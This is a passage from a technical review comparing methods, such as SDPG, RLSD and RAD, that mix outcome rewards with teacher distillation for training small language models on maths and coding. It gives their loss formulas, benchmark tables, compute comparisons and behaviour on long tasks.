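Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, make the opposite choice. Their method, SDPG, applies the teacher only to responses with a positive advantage, which are the correct responses in groups that also contain failures. The loss is

$$L_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\mathbf 1[A_i>0]\;d(c_{i,t})+\alpha\,L_{\text{ref}},$$

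where $N$ is the number of tokens in the group, $d(c_{i,t})$ is the reverse KL at a prefix in response $i$, and the last term keeps the student near its starting model. The weight $\beta$ rises over the first 50 training steps and then falls to zero by step 400.

The choice depends on the kind of teacher. SDPG's teacher is the student itself with the answer and a worked solution in its prompt. After a wrong prefix, it may still give high probability to tokens that are merely plausible continuations. The outcome signal would then lower the probability of the response while the teacher's signal raised the probability of parts of it. DiffGate's teacher is a larger model, meant to provide a training signal where GRPO provides none. For a prompt with sixteen failed responses, DiffGate gives the teacher its full weight, while SDPG skips the prompt.

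The earlier evidence from Armandpour and colleagues and from *TISD* mostly favours applying teacher guidance to failed attempts, even with privileged teachers. SDPG's results don't settle whether this is better, because Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not compare the method with and without its gate.

The table shows accuracy in percent at the end of training, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The SDPG figures are from the version with an unnormalised forward KL penalty.

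| Training | 4B, AIME'24 | 4B, AIME'25 | 1.7B, AIME'24 | 1.7B, AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.0 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Self-distillation without outcomes | – | – | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| RLSD | 37.8 | 30.0 | 17.7 | 15.8 |
| SDPG | 38.0 | 32.7 | 19.2 | 18.2 |

Self-distillation without an outcome reward reached 12.5% on AIME'24, then collapsed at around step 250, producing responses of under 300 tokens. SDPG avoided this collapse. The gate, the outcome reward, the fading teacher weight and the reference penalty could each have contributed. When the team removed the distillation term, the 4-billion-parameter student lost its early lead on both AIME sets. SDPG needs no larger model during training, but it does need worked solutions, which the team generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

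RLSD, an earlier method by Yang and colleagues, multiplies the signals instead of adding them:

$$A_i\Big[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\operatorname{clip}\big((\pi_T/\pi_S)^{\operatorname{sign}(A_i)}\big)\Big].$$

The clip keeps the ratio close to 1. In a correct response, tokens the privileged teacher favours get more of the credit, and in a wrong response they get less of the blame. No token's credit can change sign, so the teacher can't reverse the direction set by the outcome, as it did in the one-token example. RLSD's scores are close to SDPG's in the table, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from dividing the outcome's credit more finely among tokens. But when every response in a group fails, $A_i$ is zero, so the teacher's information is lost.

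### Weighting each token by its effect on success

Gates treat all the tokens in a response alike. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, estimate for each token whether following the teacher there would raise the student's reward. Their method, RAD, works as follows:

1. The student writes a batch of responses, and the teacher scores every token.
2. Every token starts with the same weight $c$, and the student takes a temporary training step on the weighted distillation loss.
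3. The temporary student writes a fresh batch of responses. A checker marks them, which gives an estimate of the direction in parameter space that raises the reward.
4. The algorithm calculates how much the reward would change if each token in the first batch had a slightly larger weight in the temporary step.
5. It raises or lowers each weight accordingly, within 1 of $c$.
6. It discards the temporary step and trains the original student with the new weights.

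For ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the score in step 4 is

$$I_t=-\eta\,\big\langle\nabla J(\theta^+),\,\nabla\ell_t(\theta)\big\rangle,$$

where $\theta^+$ are the temporary student's parameters and $\ell_t$ is the distillation loss for one token. The score is positive if lowering that loss moves the student in a direction that raises the reward. Armandpour and colleagues needed tens of thousands of continuations to measure a similar alignment. RAD estimates it for all tokens at once from one extra batch.

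The main mathematics experiments set $c=0$, so weights run from −1 to 1 and training can push the student away from the teacher. This has a surprising consequence. At the current student, $\nabla\ell_t$ equals $(k_t+1)\,s_t$, where $s_t$ is the direction that makes the token more likely. The same factor appears in the score and again in the final update. Ignoring the limits on the weights, the token's contribution to that update is therefore proportional to

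$$(k_t+1)^2\,\big\langle\nabla J(\theta^+),s_t\big\rangle\,s_t.$$

Because the factor is squared, the outcome alone now determines whether the token becomes more or less likely, while the teacher determines how much the token counts. In the arithmetic example from the first section, "add" has $k_t=1.39$ and "multiply" has −0.47, so the factor is 5.7 for "add" and 0.28 for "multiply". This version of RAD learns most from tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

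The ablations fit this account. When Chen and colleagues allowed only positive weights, so that the student could follow the teacher or ignore it but not move away from it, accuracy on four competition sets fell from 32.7% to 25.0%. Plain OPD reached 25.4% after twice as many steps. Shuffling the learned weights within each response reduced accuracy to 6.4%. It would also be useful to shuffle the teacher's log-ratios before step 4, to measure how much the information in them helps once their direction no longer counts.

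The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The teacher has 30 billion parameters and scores 65.2%. RAD-Simple leaves out the temporary step and reuses the first batch to estimate the reward direction.

| Training | 1.7B (%) | Hours | 4B (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | – | 52.4 | – |
| GRPO | 24.5 | 5.1 | 57.3 | 14.8 |
| Plain OPD | 31.1 | 14.3 | 53.1 | 12.5 |
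| RAD | 39.1 | 16.7 | 59.8 | 26.8 |
| RAD-Simple | 38.4 | 32.5 | 60.8 | 27.9 |

These are the largest gains over both plain OPD and GRPO among the methods here. On programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo student, RAD reached 58.7%, compared with 52.3% for GRPO, the best competing method. In a preliminary experiment on SWE-Bench Verified, RAD solved 50.5% of the software repairs, 3.7 percentage points more than the best alternative.

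The trial step may matter less than the general idea. Estimating the reward direction before that step gave 34.3% with the smaller student, slightly better than full RAD, but 47.2% with the larger one, compared with 55.3% for full RAD. RAD-Simple, which has no trial step, did about as well as RAD after generating the same number of responses.

*Beyond Teacher Likelihood* (2026) uses a simpler correction for reasoning over long documents, where an answer can read well and still leave out something essential. The student writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm averages the teacher's token scores within each response. It then rescales the rewards and the averages to mean zero and standard deviation one across the group. The correction for a response is its rescaled reward minus its rescaled average teacher score.

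| Response | Reward | Average teacher score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in an unusual style | 1 | −0.3 | +2 |
| Correct, in the teacher's style | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Plausible but incomplete | 0 | −0.1 | −2 |
| Clearly wrong | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

In this example, the outcome changes nothing where it matches the teacher's ranking. It raises the credit for the correct response that the teacher undervalued and lowers the credit for the plausible failure. The correction is the same for a whole response, so it can't show which omission made the answer incomplete. If all the responses have the same reward, the correction is zero.

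### Spending the outcome reward on the teacher first

A developer can also use the two signals one after the other, training the teacher on outcomes and then distilling it into the student. The makers of DeepSeek-V4 and several other large models do roughly this with their specialist teachers. Outcome training needs many rollouts, but the developer does it only once and can reuse the trained teacher for several students. Each student then gets a score at every token without groups of rollouts or a checker.

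Reward shaping theory gives this order some support, because the token scores of an ideal teacher trained from the student's own starting model already include the task outcome.

A high-scoring teacher doesn't ensure that the student improves much. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 200 steps of plain OPD raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score by less than one point, although the teacher was almost 13 points ahead. Thinking Machines Lab's student caught up much faster with its teacher, which had been made by training the student's own base model with reinforcement learning. That teacher differed from the student only in what it had learned from outcome training, which probably made its per-token scores much easier for the student to use.

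This approach still measures success by having the teacher write the continuations, so the second stage would not reveal moves that a smaller student can't follow up. On WebShop, testing the student's own outcomes, as OG-OPD does, improved on plain OPD even with a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, so giving the student some outcome feedback also seems worthwhile.

### Compute, repeated runs and long tasks

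A combined method's lead over plain OPD means little if it used far more computation. Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh gave DiffGate and GRPO sixteen rollouts per prompt but plain OPD only one, so DiffGate took 8 to 13 times as long to train as plain OPD. The extra rollouts could account for some of its advantage. The comparison between DiffGate and GRPO is much fairer, since their training times differed by at most 12.5%.

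Chen and colleagues matched the total number of generated responses by comparing 100 steps of RAD with 200 steps of the alternatives. In mathematics, RAD took 17% longer than plain OPD with the smaller student and about twice as long with the larger one. GRPO trained for much less time than RAD in both cases, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two is better for the same GPU hours.

Only the MemOPD experiments repeat training, with five seeds for both PPO and MemOPD. The variation between seeds was about 0.02 on every task, far smaller than the gains. DiffGate's results come from one run per setting, so differences of one or two points are weak evidence. The uncertainty figures for RAD describe variation between sampled answers, not between training runs.

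None of these experiments involves tasks that take many hours. MemOPD's longest searches take the agent about 21 seconds on average. The software repairs in the RAD experiment are the closest to long, real-world tasks, but they are much shorter than the longest tasks METR uses to evaluate frontier models.

Length matters because successes usually become rarer as tasks get longer. If the student succeeds 5% of the time, a group of 16 independent attempts fails completely 44% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, this rises to 85%. The methods respond very differently to such a group:

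| Method | What the student learns from when every attempt fails |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of GRPO and OPD | The teacher, at its usual weight |
| DiffGate | The teacher, at full weight |
| SDPG and RLSD | Neither teacher nor outcome |
| RAD with $c=0$ | Nothing, if every group in the extra batch fails |

When the student almost never completes a task, the first two methods are close to ordinary distillation and carry the same risk of improving the student's agreement with the teacher without improving its success. SDPG, RLSD and RAD avoid that risk but may not train the student at all. A developer could start some attempts near the end of a solved task, as in the curriculum that trains on the final turns first. The student would then succeed more often, and the developer could again use the outcome to tell which of the teacher's suggestions help.
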